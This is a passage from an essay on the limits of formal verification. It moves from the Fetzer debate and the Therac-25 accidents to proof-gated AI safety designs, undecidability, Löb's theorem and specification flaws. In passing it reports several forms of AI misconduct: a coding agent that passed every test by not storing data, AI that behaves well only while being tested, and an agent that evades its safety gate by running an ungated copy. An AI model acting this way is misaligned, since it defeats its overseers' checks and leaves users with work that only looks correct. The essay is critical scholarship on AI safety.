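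Nancy Leveson, another of the ten signatories, corrected him within the hour. She had been an expert witness in two lawsuits over the machine, the Therac-25. It had released the correct radiation, but without the filter that should have weakened the beam before it reached the patient. Even if Johnson's routine had been proved correct and had run on a processor that never failed, the patients would still have received the unfiltered beam. Leveson blamed bad programming, so a proof might have exposed the fault, but only if it had been about the filter.

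### Attempts to refute the argument outright

Peter Ladkin, who works on system safety, believed he could refute this argument in five lines. In *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list, Ladkin (2019) argues that verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and that Fetzer left specifications out. Suppose the specification is logically equivalent to TRUE, such as "the pump delivers a dose or it does not". Every physical pump satisfies this, including a broken one, and the proof takes a single step. So someone can verify at least one real program running on real hardware with complete certainty.

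Ladkin had been giving this argument in talks since the early 1990s. He also wrote it up for a journal, but the reviewer disliked it. In a second message, Ladkin said he still did not understand what people thought was wrong with it. The argument is logically valid, and it refutes the claim that nobody can ever verify a running program. But in his abstract, Fetzer denied only that verification could be a "generally applicable and completely reliable" method, and one trivial exception doesn't make a method generally applicable.

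The example still shows how far Fetzer's argument extends. If a specification forbids anything the pump could physically do, such as delivering more than L, then a proof that the pump meets the specification needs an empirical premise that rules this out. Certainty is therefore possible only when the specification forbids nothing the pump could do, and there would be little reason to write one like that.

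In 2015 the logician Selmer Bringsjord objected instead that Fetzer's position refutes itself. He compared Fetzer to someone who uses a rule of inference to argue that the rule is invalid. He granted Fetzer's underlying insight that real-world causation is messy and unreliable. One way to develop the objection is to apply Fetzer's argument to his own brain, which is also a physical system. If nobody can be certain that a physical system has carried out a procedure correctly, then Fetzer can't be certain that he reasoned correctly from his premises to his conclusion.

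Fetzer can accept this. He concludes that we cannot be certain about causal systems, and he can hold that conclusion without being certain of it, as he holds everything else he knows by using his brain. He would refute himself if he said that no one should believe the output of a physical process, but T2 allows proofs to count as evidence, so he can treat his own argument as evidence too. The charge is stronger against the tone of the 1988 abstract than against the 1990 theses.

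A third objection is partly about terminology. Hähnle (2022), in *Program and Code*, uses "program" for the mathematical object and "code" for what the machine executes. He accuses Fetzer of fallaciously inferring that nobody can verify programs from the premise that nobody can formally verify code. But Fetzer's "algorithm" roughly corresponds to Hähnle's "program", and Fetzer's "program" is Hähnle's "code". Once we translate the terms, the two agree about what people can prove but disagree about how much the remaining gap matters.

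### How wide the gap is

William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young addressed that question in one of the 1989 letters, which Barwise quotes. Their example was an AND gate, a circuit that should output 1 exactly when both its inputs are 1. They accepted that physical gates do not always behave like their mathematical counterparts, but they thought the difference was small enough to make Fetzer's objections "inconsequential". They also thought that anyone who denied all connection between the gate and the mathematical function would have to deny that physical science is possible. They regarded verification as a physical science that aimed at highly accurate predictions.

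Fetzer never denied all connection, so the last part doesn't answer him. The first part is a good reply, but it should say how small "small" is. Suppose each gate errs once in 10²⁰ operations. A chip with a billion gates, each operating a billion times a second, performs 10¹⁸ operations a second, so it would make an error about every hundred seconds. Computers that run for months without trouble must do much better than that, or correct most of their errors. We know this from watching computers run for months, and Fetzer said we have to rely on this kind of knowledge. Chips can also have design mistakes. *Philosophical Aspects of Program Verification* (Fetzer, 1991), a later survey of the dispute, cites a newspaper report of a flaw in Intel's best new chip.

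Hähnle gives more detailed reasons for thinking the gap is small in practice. The tools that turn a program into running code introduce very few errors, and engineers build error correction into memory and communication. Verification researchers know about the gap and choose their methods with it in mind. They can also decide which aspects of a program matter for a given use and model only those. His example of this is a short procedure that prints a number and then returns the next one. Before a proof can begin, someone must decide whether a correct description of the procedure includes the printing and, if so, which printer it describes and what happens when none is connected. Without a decision about what to leave out, Hähnle says, the list of physical details never ends and Fetzer's criticism applies.

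He also compares programs with other engineered things, such as bridges. A bridge has to be built from its mathematical design on a construction site, while a mouse click turns a program into running code through automatic and very reliable steps. So a proof about a program has fewer chances to diverge from the real thing than a calculation about a bridge has, at least until the program has to deal with something other than a computer.

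The journal's editor invited John Dobson and Brian Randell to put the dispute in perspective, and they criticized both sides. They said that verification researchers had oversold their work, and that Fetzer had confused the reasons why something is so with the usually weaker reasons people have for believing it. In their view, a proof of correctness gives people reasons to believe that a program will execute correctly. Nobody can ever prove that hypothesis, only falsify it, but a proof does show that certain kinds of error are impossible.

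The pump's dose stays below L because of a long chain of physical causes involving voltages and a motor. The seven-line proof gives us a reason to expect this, as a weather forecast gives us a reason to expect rain. This position is sensible, and accepting it means conceding nearly everything in T2. I would hesitate to call it a reply to Fetzer, except that he wrote as though defeating the guarantee also defeated the method.

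### Barwise on models and the things they model

Barwise, who edited a column on computers for American mathematicians, asked how we can learn anything about physical things from mathematics, and described two ways. In the axiomatic method, people state assumptions about the world as axioms and derive theorems from them, as Euclid did for lines and triangles. The theorems are true if the axioms are. In mathematical modelling, which is more common, people build a model of the phenomenon from familiar mathematical objects and prove theorems about the model, which match the facts only as far as the model does.

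Both methods give conditional results, and usually nobody can prove the "if" part mathematically. Barwise concluded that program verification is a branch of applied mathematics, with the same limits as the other branches. A correct proof about a model of a computer is no more doubtful than a theorem about a model of anything else, if the evidence for both models is equally good. He thought models of computers were "in above average shape", because people built the machines and understand them fairly well.

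Barwise considered whether programs might be a special case because a program makes things happen, whereas an equation for an orbit doesn't move the planet. He answered that "program" can mean an abstract type or a physical instance of that type, such as the copy in the pump's memory. Only the instance causes anything, and the proof is about the type. But people can also model the instance's causal role, which they understand better than most causes in nature.

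One part of his account fits programs badly. He wrote that axioms which are only close to the truth still give conclusions close to the truth, if the world is "continuous enough". This holds for a bridge, where a small error in the steel's stiffness causes a small error in the predicted sag. In a computer, one wrong bit can turn a tiny dose into an enormous one. Chip designers deal with this by making each circuit push its voltage back towards the level for 0 or 1, so that small disturbances die out. The model of a computer is therefore exactly right nearly all the time and occasionally very wrong. A bridge builder can allow for error by adding steel, but someone relying on a program proof needs to know how often the model fails.

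Barwise called the central mistake the Fallacy of Identification, the failure to distinguish a mathematical model from the thing it models. Mathematicians make this mistake naturally because their intuitions about the real thing guide them to theorems about the model, so they have to separate the two once the proof is finished. Barwise thought Fetzer saw this clearly in the case of computers and that Fetzer's opponents didn't. When Fetzer pressed them, they preferred to call verification a physical science rather than admit that their theorems were about models. Barwise thought they conceded too much, because the theorems are real mathematics and the evidence that the model fits is separate.

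Barwise then accused Fetzer of the same fallacy about proofs, because Fetzer had assumed that a real proof is a formal proof. He argued that formal proofs are logicians' models of proof, and that mathematicians had been proving things for thousands of years before anyone invented them. The models omit some ordinary reasoning, such as when a mathematician proves one case and remarks that the others follow by symmetry. Barwise knew of no formal system with a general rule for this, and he worried that a proof checker would reject the clearest proofs of a program's correctness. That worry has faded, since modern proof systems have commands that expand many symmetry arguments into formal steps, but his warning that errors often enter in the translation from English to a formal specification still applies.

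### Program correctness and system correctness

In the most important part of his paper, after disagreeing with Fetzer, Barwise wrote that program verification begs at least half the questions. It checks whether a program carries out a given algorithm, but people buy a computer system to accomplish something in the world. He therefore distinguished program correctness from computer system correctness, which means that the machine carries out the intended real-world task. Establishing the latter requires a model of the surroundings and the users as well as the computer, an idea he credited to the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith.

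Four separate claims then have to hold.

| Claim | How people can support it |
|---|---|
| The program carries out the algorithm on the model of the computer | Proof |
| The model of the computer fits the actual computer | Evidence, usually strong |
| In the model of the surroundings, the algorithm accomplishes the task | Proof |
| The model of the surroundings fits the actual surroundings | Evidence, often weak |

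Fetzer's argument concerns the second claim, but Barwise thought the fourth was far more troubling. A good model of a user might have to include her beliefs about the program, what she is likely to want from it, and whether she can use a mouse quickly. He wrote that modelling a computer or the solar system is "a piece of cake" by comparison. Many of the faults that survive into widely used programs arise because the designers failed to anticipate a situation or a use, not because of programming errors. In ordinary applied mathematics, people correct a model after it fails, but Barwise remarked that we may not be around to do so after a failure in air traffic control or a missile defence system.

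McCarthy wrote his control tower example in the same month, September 1989. His list of assumptions about sensors, radios and pilots belongs in the fourth row. He and Barwise agreed that this was applied mathematics, but Barwise was more worried about how good it would be.

### What proofs and tests each contribute

Lawrence Paulson, who co-signed one of the 1989 letters against Fetzer, judges in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025) that the argument works only against someone who thinks verification lets us abandon testing completely. That seems right, although McCarthy's stated goal and the remark that Martin attributed to Hoare show that some people did think this. Against anyone else, the argument establishes that nobody can be certain how a physical object will behave, which is true in all engineering. Martin made the same point about an engine,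 which will behave as predicted if its parts behave as modelled. Engineers cannot be certain that the parts will do so, but that is no reason to stop calculating.

Paulson prefers a critique by his colleague Avra Cohn, who had worked on proofs about the VIPER microprocessor. She objected to specific claims that exaggerated what people had verified, rather than making a philosophical argument. Such criticism is more useful to a buyer because it shows which premises a particular proof relies on.

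Fetzer's remedy was testing, which he thought mattered most when lives were at stake. But Paulson points out that an experienced motorist can predict from a short drive how a car will handle a steep hill, while a computer is more like a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. If the dose limiter's x and L each take up 64 bits, there are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible pairs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take roughly 10²² years.

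The proof covers all those pairs at once, so if it is sound, a few thousand tests on the actual pump don't have to find mistakes in the program's logic. They can check whether the processor compares and copies numbers correctly and whether the motor delivers what the program specifies. That leaves much less to test, though the tests could still miss a rare combination of values that makes the processor fail.

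The developers of the seL4 kernel divide the work in a similar way. Gerwin Klein told Paulson that they test code that the proof assumes is correct, unverified configurations, performance and timing, and how the kernel works with other software. They also test verified code to confirm that its interface is the one they intended. That last test could fail even if the processor and the proof were both correct, because the specification was wrong.

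## The case that a logic-based AI could be proved safe

The pump program and the seL4 kernel each do a job fixed in advance. Some researchers want to prove the safety of an AI that picks its own actions across many kinds of task. The design best suited to proof is a logic-based artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would store its knowledge as logical sentences and choose actions by inference from them. Nobody has built one, and the leading AI systems of 2026 are instead neural networks, which compute their outputs from enormous collections of numbers adjusted automatically during training.

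The program that runs a neural network is fairly short, and someone could prove that it does the arithmetic correctly. But that proof wouldn't show whether the network's next output is sensible. The output depends on the network's weights, which nobody wrote or understands in detail. In a logic-based AGI, people could read the sentences that led to an action, and a proof checker could test every step from those sentences to the action.

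### Robots that need a proof before they act

Selmer Bringsjord, the logician who accused Fetzer of refuting himself, has long argued for machines of this kind. In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (2006), Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello asked how people could know in advance that a hospital robot would behave ethically. They proposed that a robot should act only when there is a proof that the action is permissible. The proof would use a deontic logic, which extends ordinary logic with symbols for what an agent ought to do or may do.

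The robot's overseers first choose an ethical code. The code can combine theories, such as a utilitarian rule for painkiller doses and a stricter, duty-based rule for mercy killing. Ethicists write it in English and logicians translate it into formulas. They add general truths, such as those about the order of events in time, and local facts, such as the hospital's floor plan. A reasoning program then tries to prove from all these formulas whether an action is permissible. If it can't, the robot stops and a team of people works out the answer with an interactive prover.

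Bringsjord and colleagues compared four ethical codes using an example set in 2020, in an intensive care unit with two robots. Robot R1 looks after a patient on life support, and could switch off the life support to obtain organs for five people on waiting lists. Robot R2 looks after a patient in severe pain, and could delay an expensive drug to save money.

| Code | Rule for R1 | Rule for R2 | Does it follow that both patients get proper care? |
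|---|---|---|---|
| J | End life support | None | No |
| O | None | Do not delay the drug | No |
| J* | End life support | Delay the drug | No |
| O* | Do not end life support | Do not delay the drug | Yes |

Code O fails because it has no rule for R1 and so implies nothing about the life support, although it contains no bad instruction. Under O*, R1 ought to leave the life support on and R2 ought to deliver the drug. To conclude that the robots actually do these things, Bringsjord and colleagues assumed that the robots meet their obligations. That is a large assumption, because a robot with a jammed arm may fail to do what it ought, and no deontic logic can prevent that.

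They ended by discussing three problems with their own method. The most interesting is a puzzle from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm about a surgeon, Jones, who neglects a duty:

```
1  Jones ought to operate.
2  It ought to be that if Jones operates, he tells the patient.
3  If Jones does not operate, he ought not to tell the patient.
4  Jones does not operate.
5  Jones ought to tell the patient.        from 1 and 2
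6  Jones ought not to tell the patient.    from 3 and 4
```

Lines 1 to 4 could easily all be true in a hospital. But standard deontic logic has an axiom that nobody ought both to do something and not to do it, so lines 5 and 6 produce a contradiction. In ordinary logic, everything follows from a contradiction. If P holds, then "P or Q" holds for any Q, and if P is also false, Q must hold. If Q is "this action is permissible", a robot with these four sentences about Jones could prove that any action was permissible. Bringsjord and colleagues knew that standard deontic logic breaks down on such cases and were adapting other logics that can handle them.

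They worried less about speed, even though proofs take longer to find in more expressive logics. They guessed that a robot would need at most about four million formulas, which reasoning programs of the time could already handle. They also accepted that the method is useless where people cannot state an ethical code in clear English, and advised keeping robots out of life-or-death situations of that kind.

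AGI-09's *Conference Schedule*, for a March 2009 meeting of AGI researchers, lists a talk by Bringsjord called "Unethical but Rule-Bound Robots Would Kill Us All". R1 under code J* would fit the title, since it would follow its rules perfectly and kill its patient. With a logic-based AI, people can check that certain sentences never follow from what the machine knows, but this doesn't make it the only kind of AI that can be safe. People can also prove things about a system whose inner workings aren't logical, if something simple stands between it and the world.

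### A gate around an AI that nobody understands

In *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof*, Omohundro (2013) called proof the best current technique for guaranteeing safety. He and the physicist Max Tegmark went further in *Provably safe systems*, arguing that the only way to guarantee safe, controlled AGI is to build AGIs that provably satisfy requirements set by humans (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023).

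The argument is that an AGI's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions, so people don't need to understand the AGI as long as they control what it does. Proponents would formally describe the relevant physical, digital and social systems, define guardrails, and require the AGI to supply a safety proof with each action it recommends. A proof checker would accept or reject each proof, so nobody would have to trust the AGI.

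If "guarantee" means a proof, the "only path" claim is true almost by definition, and the important question is what the proof assumes. *Provably safe systems* also argues that if no proof of safety exists, malicious AGIs will very likely find vulnerabilities and exploit them. That doesn't follow, because a system can be secure even if nobody has proved it. Still, relying on an unproved system is risky when an attacker can try far more ideas than its designers could.

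The fullest statement of this approach has seventeen authors, among them the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a family of designs with three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable
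- a verifier, which produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model

They noted that without a world model, people can verify only how outputs relate to inputs, as with McCarthy's input-output specifications.

Dalrymple and colleagues ranked possible versions of each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

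| Component | Near the bottom | In the middle | At the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Assumptions hidden in the training data | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Safety specification | Human judges' intuitions | Hand-written rules for limited properties | A formula for everything people might want, in all contexts |
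| Verifier | Improvised tests | A search that would eventually cover every input if it ran forever | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

The top entry for world models is less impressive than it looks, because a guarantee can qualify for it without covering anything in the world. The dose limiter's guarantee that x ends at or below L qualifies because it holds whatever the hospital is like, but it holds that widely only because it covers the value of x and nothing in the hospital.

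Their case against relying on tests is strong. Testers evaluated ChatGPT for several months before its release, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day. A future AI might also recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. A proof that covers every input avoids both problems. They also point to bridges, about 25% of which collapsed within a decade when built in the 1870s. Engineers later used a deeper theory to bring the rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports the value of theory, but nobody has a theory of how people respond to a chatbot's advice that is nearly as good as the theory of loads on steel.

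Critics say the world is too complex to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every other approach to safety also relies on assumptions about the world but leaves them unstated. They add that an AI could reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans only if sufficiently accurate models were possible. I find this last reply weak, because the AI's model might be in a form that nobody can audit, and the method needs one that people can trust.

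How much a world model has to contain depends on the task. For translating code from C into Rust, proponents of proving AI safe ask for little more than the permitted inputs and a description of what an attacker can do. For a medical diagnosis system, they ask for a model of the human body.

### ARIA's programme in 2026

Dalrymple (2023) suggested in *Mathematics for Safe AI* that combining scientific world models with proofs might let people benefit from powerful AI without harm. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) then put £59 million into this idea through a programme called Safeguarded AI. In early 2024, the programme's planners aimed to show that the most capable AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. They hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should reach the world only through a verifiable "gatekeeper".

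The programme has since changed course, for two reasons given in Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026. AI progressed faster than the planners had expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to building verification tools. International agreement on gatekeepers also began to look less likely, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, adds that events had disproved the hypothesis that developers might keep high-risk AI from becoming openly available. A gatekeeper offers limited protection if people can obtain a similar AI without one.

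ARIA also dropped a planned funding call for applications that combine software with physical systems, and made cybersecurity the main focus. In mid-2026 it was inviting teams to build and verify security-critical components, or to attack them. Dalrymple has become an adviser, and Nora Ammann directs the programme, which is due to finish at the end of 2027.

So the largest effort to grow out of this idea now mainly uses AI to produce verified software and control systems, rather than to build a gate around a general AI. Ammann writes that as proof search scales up, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Writing down the theorem for such a gate shows exactly which specs and assumptions would have to be trusted.

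### The theorem and its conditions

Suppose an agent has a knowledge base K, a collection of sentences that includes a formal definition of Safe, general facts about the world, and the latest sensor readings. Some other program, perhaps a neural network, proposes an action a together with a candidate proof p. The agent then runs this code:

```
if Check(K, p, Safe(a))
then execute a
else skip
```

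Check is a proof checker that accepts only if p is a valid proof of Safe(a) from K. The code has the same shape as the dose limiter, with a proof check in place of the test x > L. The theorem is that no action the agent executes is harmful, given four things:

- **Sound inference:** the checker's rules lead from true sentences only to true sentences.
- **Specification premise:** whatever the formal definition of safety admits is in fact harmless.
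- **World premise:** the sentences the agent reasons from are true of the world.
- **Machine premise:** the physical computer executes the code as the abstract machine says.

The derivation takes seven lines.

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The computer executes a | Supposition |
| 2 | On the abstract machine, the code executes a only if Check has accepted a proof of Safe(a) from K | Program proof |
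| 3 | Check accepted a proof of Safe(a) from K | Lines 1 and 2, machine premise |
| 4 | If every sentence in K is true, then Safe(a) is true | Line 3, sound inference |
| 5 | Every sentence in K is true | World premise |
| 6 | Safe(a) is true | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | a is harmless | Line 6, specification premise |

Since a could be any action, the conclusion covers everything the agent ever does through this gate.

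Mathematicians could prove line 2 and the soundness of the checker's rules today. The other three premises concern a physical computer, the state of the world and the meaning of a formula, and each is used on only one line. If a memory error flips the bit that holds the checker's verdict, line 3 fails. If K has the wrong weight for a patient, line 5 fails. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* makes this point about Bringsjord's robots, which could act unethically even with a perfect ethical reasoner if their perception supplied wrong inputs. If Safe means only that the patient's heart will be beating in an hour, line 7 fails when the agent gives a drug that destroys the kidneys. In the discussion *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, one contributor objects that proving software harmless to everything else would require encoding every way it could do harm.

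Line 5 is stronger than the theorem requires. A proof normally uses only a few of the sentences in K, and only those have to be true. An auditor can list them from the proof and check each one. Nobody can make such a list for a neural network's output, so the list may be the most useful feature of the logical design, even for someone who doubts the guarantee.

If K contains a contradiction, however, it proves Safe(a) for every action, so the gate blocks nothing. This would happen if two sensors disagreed about whether a bed is empty and the agent stored both readings as facts. A careful designer would instead store "sensor 3 reports that the bed is empty", which is true even when the sensor is wrong. But K would then need more sentences about when to believe sensor 3.

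The theorem also holds for an agent that never does anything. When the code finds no proof, it skips the action, which can cause harm. A ventilator that pauses until it has a proof could kill the patient. Bringsjord and colleagues required their robots to perform obligatory actions as well as avoid forbidden ones, which covers such cases in theory. Performing obligatory actions is harder, though, because the agent has to find the right proof in time, while it can avoid forbidden actions by refusing to act without a proof.

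### What happened to "provably secure" encryption

Cryptographers have relied on conditional theorems like this for decades. Luke Muehlhauser drew on their experience in *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which worked on the theory of safe AGI.

In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that an attacker could decrypt messages in his system only if they could factor a very large number. People called such systems "provably secure", although nobody has proved that factoring is hard. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker who could trick a user into decrypting a chosen message could break the system much more easily. The formal definition of an attack had left this out, so the specification premise failed. Attackers have also broken encryption by measuring a computer's power use or radiation,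 which the abstract machine doesn't have.

Sometimes the proof itself was wrong. A team published a digital signature scheme in 2007 with a four-page security proof, and two years later others showed that the scheme was easy to break. A proof checker would probably have exposed that mistake, but it would not have helped against Rivest's attack.

Muehlhauser concluded that, all else equal, proofs can make people more confident in a system, but never certain. That seems right. His slogan for MIRI's message about safe AGI ended, "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work." The post doesn't support "definitely", and plenty of unproved software works. The slogan is more plausible if it means that nobody should risk the world on an unproved AGI. MIRI didn't expect anyone to verify a whole AGI. It mentioned the possibility of making only the top control layer suitable for proof, which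 is close to the gate described here.

### Whether undecidability rules out a proof

Some critics think that no proof of this kind can exist. *On Controllability of AI (2020)* quotes the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel, who very much doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe in advance, except for a fictitious design that needs an infeasible amount of computation. He also warned that a proof based on current physics might lose relevance when physicists next revise their theories. These doubts concern computation and the proof's assumptions about the world, but there is also a purely mathematical objection.

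In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied this to AI in 2021. Suppose someone had a program, Harm, that could decide for any program whether running it would harm people. Take any program T and input I, and build a new program:

```
run T on I, cut off from the outside world
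then do something harmful
```

The new program does harm exactly when T stops. If Harm existed, we could use it to solve Turing's halting problem for every T and I. That is impossible, so Harm cannot exist. Alfonseca and colleagues took this to show that total containment of a superintelligent AI is impossible in principle.

The mathematics is correct, but it only rules out a method that gives the right answer for every program, including programs built to defeat it. It doesn't rule out a proof for a particular AI, because the designers need a proof about only one program, and they can write that program so that the proof is easy.

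No method can decide, for every program C, whether {true} C {x ≤ L} holds, because C might run T on I and then set x to L + 1. The seven-line proof about the dose limiter is still valid. Whether a program can crash is also undecidable in general, but that did not prevent Claude's no-crash proofs.

A verifier that never makes a mistake must sometimes return "don't know", and the gated agent then skips the action. Undecidability therefore makes the agent skip some harmless actions, which makes it less useful but doesn't cause any harmful action. How much usefulness it loses depends on the task. A proof that a certain dose is safe might be short, but the agent may often have to refuse to run a program that a stranger has sent.

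Rina Panigrahy and Vatsal Sharan gave a subtler argument in 2025. They called a system safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume it is safe, and an AGI if it always matches or exceeds human ability. They proved that no system can be all three. For any system A, they construct a program G that queries A on whether G ever stops. G runs forever if A outputs "yes", and stops if A outputs "no" or gives no answer. Both "yes" and "no" would be false, so a safe A has to give no answer, and then G stops. A person who trusts A can work this out and correctly answer that G stops. Since A can't give that answer, it doesn't match human ability and is not an AGI.

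This result limits how general a safe system can be, if an AGI is defined as a system that never does worse than a person at anything. It doesn't make A dangerous, since A only declined to answer. Most people who want an AGI would presumably accept one that was better than doctors at medicine but couldn't answer a trick question about itself.

These replies don't answer Goertzel's worry about how much work a proof would take, because a proof can exist and still be too long for anyone to find. *On Controllability of AI* also quotes the intuition that proving any non-trivial property of an extremely complex system is most likely impossible. The October 2026 proofs make that intuition less convincing for software, but they help little with hospitals, where people first have to decide which sentences belong in K.

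### An agent that rewrites its own code

The theorem assumes that the gate stays in place, but an AGI that improves itself might replace it. In a 2008 post that MIRI quotes, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that the only way he could see to create a friendly AI was to build a mind whose changes to itself were "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic".

Yudkowsky explained the appeal of proof in 2005. If an agent had an independent 1% chance of making a mistake in each rewrite, it would have only about a 37% chance of getting through a hundred rewrites without one. He argued that risk doesn't accumulate this way over the steps of a formal proof, and that if the axioms are consistent, a proof with ten thousand steps is as reliable as one with ten.

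Consider a rewrite as an action r, "replace my code with N". The agent needs a proof of Safe(r), and so a proof that whatever N does later will be safe. Suppose N has the same gate and the same knowledge base. The agent can prove that N will execute only actions that K proves safe. To finish the argument, it must also prove this from K, for every action a:

If K proves Safe(a), then Safe(a).

A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 limits when K can prove this. It applies to any theory that includes enough arithmetic to express statements about its own proofs. If such a theory proves "if P is provable in this theory, then P", it already proves P. So K can prove the sentence above only for actions that it already proves safe, and the agent can't approve N in advance for actions it hasn't yet examined.

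A designer might try adding the missing sentence to K as an axiom. This helps for one generation, because the enlarged knowledge base can prove that a successor using K is safe, but not that a successor using the enlarged knowledge base is. If the designer instead writes the axiom to refer to the enlarged knowledge base, Löb's theorem implies that every action is provably safe, so the gate lets every action through.

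The simplest way round the problem is to let the agent rewrite everything except the gate. The seven-line derivation doesn't depend on where a and p come from, so the agent could replace the program that proposes actions with a far more capable one, and the theorem would still hold. People would have to decide on any changes to the gate, using whatever evidence they have that its logic is sound.

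The definition of Safe would also have to rule out bypassing the gate, for example by renting a computer elsewhere and running an ungated copy on it, or by persuading a person to do so. This rule is much harder to write as a formula than a limit on a dose.

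## Whether a specification can say what safety means

The gate lets an agent take an action a only if there is a proof of Safe(a), so it blocks only the harms that the definition of Safe excludes. The specification premise is that the definition excludes them all. No proof can establish this, because it depends on what people meant. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in 1979 that the step from what people want to a formula is informal. People can still look for evidence, starting with programs much simpler than an AI.

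### Smith's factoring program

In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith imagined a programmer who wants to split a number C into two factors and writes this specification: given C, produce A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer writes a program, proves that it meets the specification, and tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. It returns 1 and 14, because it returns 1 and C for every input.

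The proof is sound, since 1 × 14 is 14. The programmer had forgotten to exclude 1, and now adds a requirement that neither A nor B equal 1. A program that returns −1 and −14 provably meets the new specification.

Smith stopped there, but the repairs can continue.

| Specification | An answer it allows for 14 |
|---|---|
| A × B = C | 1 and 14 |
| The same, and neither A nor B is 1 | −1 and −14 |
| The same, and both are positive | 28 and ½ |
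| The same, and both are whole numbers | 2 and 7, in either order |

The last version has the opposite fault. No program can meet it when C is 13, because no answer exists. The programmer has to add a precondition that C is a product of two smaller whole numbers. No further repairs are needed after that, because mathematicians already have an exact idea of a proper factor, and anyone can compare the formula with it. Nobody has an equally exact idea of harm, so a designer who repairs a definition of Safe can't tell which repair is the last.

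According to Smith, a proof of correctness only shows that two formal descriptions, the program and the specification, are compatible. He wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". He still thought such proofs were useful, because trying to write one makes people state their assumptions in full and often reveals simple mistakes. Even without a proof, the factoring mistake would show up the first time someone ran the program, but a mistake in the definition of Safe might go unnoticed until someone got hurt.

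### A contract for a refrigerator

Smith's second example is a contract with an outside supplier for a refrigerator. The buyer wants wording precise enough that any product satisfying it will be acceptable. A first draft might require an internal temperature between 3 and 6 degrees, at most 200 watts of electricity, a manufacturing cost under $100 and a volume of half a cubic metre. A cold plastic bag could meet those terms. The buyer also assumed, without writing it down, that the refrigerator would weigh less than a ton, make no loud noise, and not throw out projectiles when someone opens the door.

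The draft is also too strict. A customer could put a running toaster in the appliance, turn it upside down, or unplug it, then complain that it isn't a refrigerator because the temperature inside rose. To rule out such complaints, the contract would have to describe proper use, which means describing kitchens and the people in them.

Real contracts have these gaps and mostly work, because the supplier knows what refrigerators are for. Smith remarked that computer programs lacked this kind of common sense. The best AI models now have a good deal of it, and one that designed a refrigerator would hardly need a clause about projectiles. But this adds little to the gate's protection, because the proof checker checks each action only against the formula. The designers would again have to trust the model to avoid harms that the formula omits.

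Current models also don't always fill the gaps in a specification as people would want. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the database passed every test. If someone had turned those tests into a formal specification, the agent could have proved that the database met it without storing the data.

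It is also unclear whose wishes the formula should express. In Smith's example, the people want peace, the President thinks peace requires a strong defence, and the Defense Department thinks a strong defence requires nuclear weapons. Several steps later, a technician has to write a program that responds to the difference between two volts and four. The program may do exactly what the technician intended and still not be what the people wanted. In a hospital, the patient, the family and the doctor may disagree about whether another week on a ventilator is a harm, and whoever writes the formula has to choose one of their views.

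### The wrong theorem for the Therac-25

Ralph Johnson's proposal for preventing radiation overdoses, in the thread that Fetzer had opened as Philosophy Dept, shows how a specification can fail even when its author is thinking hard about safety. With X as the most power the machine may ever emit, his check looked like this:

```
EmitPower(power) {
  if power < X then
    turn on the beam at that power
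}
```

The reasoning is the same as for the dose limiter, and it is valid.

But Nancy Leveson corrected this account, saying that the radiation had been at its correct level and the filter was missing. The investigation she and Clark Turner published in 1993 supports this and explains what "correct" meant. The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a metal target, and a filter then spread out the X-rays. This beam was about a hundred times stronger than the one used for electron treatment. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each kind of treatment.

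In Tyler, Texas, in 1986, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and changed the entry to electrons within eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. The software moved the turntable to the electron position but left the beam at X-ray strength. In Yakima, Washington, in 1987, the operator wanted X-rays, but the turntable was in a third position, used for aiming, with no target or filter in the beam's path.

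| Requirement | Tyler | Yakima |
|---|---|---|
| The beam never exceeds the highest level that any treatment needs | Held | Held |
| The beam has the right level for the treatment on the operator's screen | Broken | Held |
| The beam is at X-ray level only when the target and filter are in its path | Broken | Broken |

Johnson's theorem, in the first row, would have held throughout both accidents, and no other value of X would have fixed this. If X is high enough for ordinary X-ray treatment, the routine also permits the accidents. If X is lower, the machine can't give X-ray treatment. The same beam treats a patient when the filter is in place and can be fatal when it isn't, so a specification that mentions only power can't distinguish treatment from accident.

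The third row would have been worth trying to prove. The Yakima fault was in a one-byte counter that wrapped round to zero on every 256th pass, and the program skipped checking the turntable when the counter was zero. Testers could easily miss such a rare fault, but a proof on an abstract machine with wrap-around arithmetic would have failed and led someone to the counter. The third row is much easier to write after reading about the accidents, though. Johnson chose the first because he had heard that the machine emitted too much power, which was the common story at the time. His specification expressed that story faithfully, but the story was mistaken about how the machine could kill.

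### Weld and Etzioni's First Law

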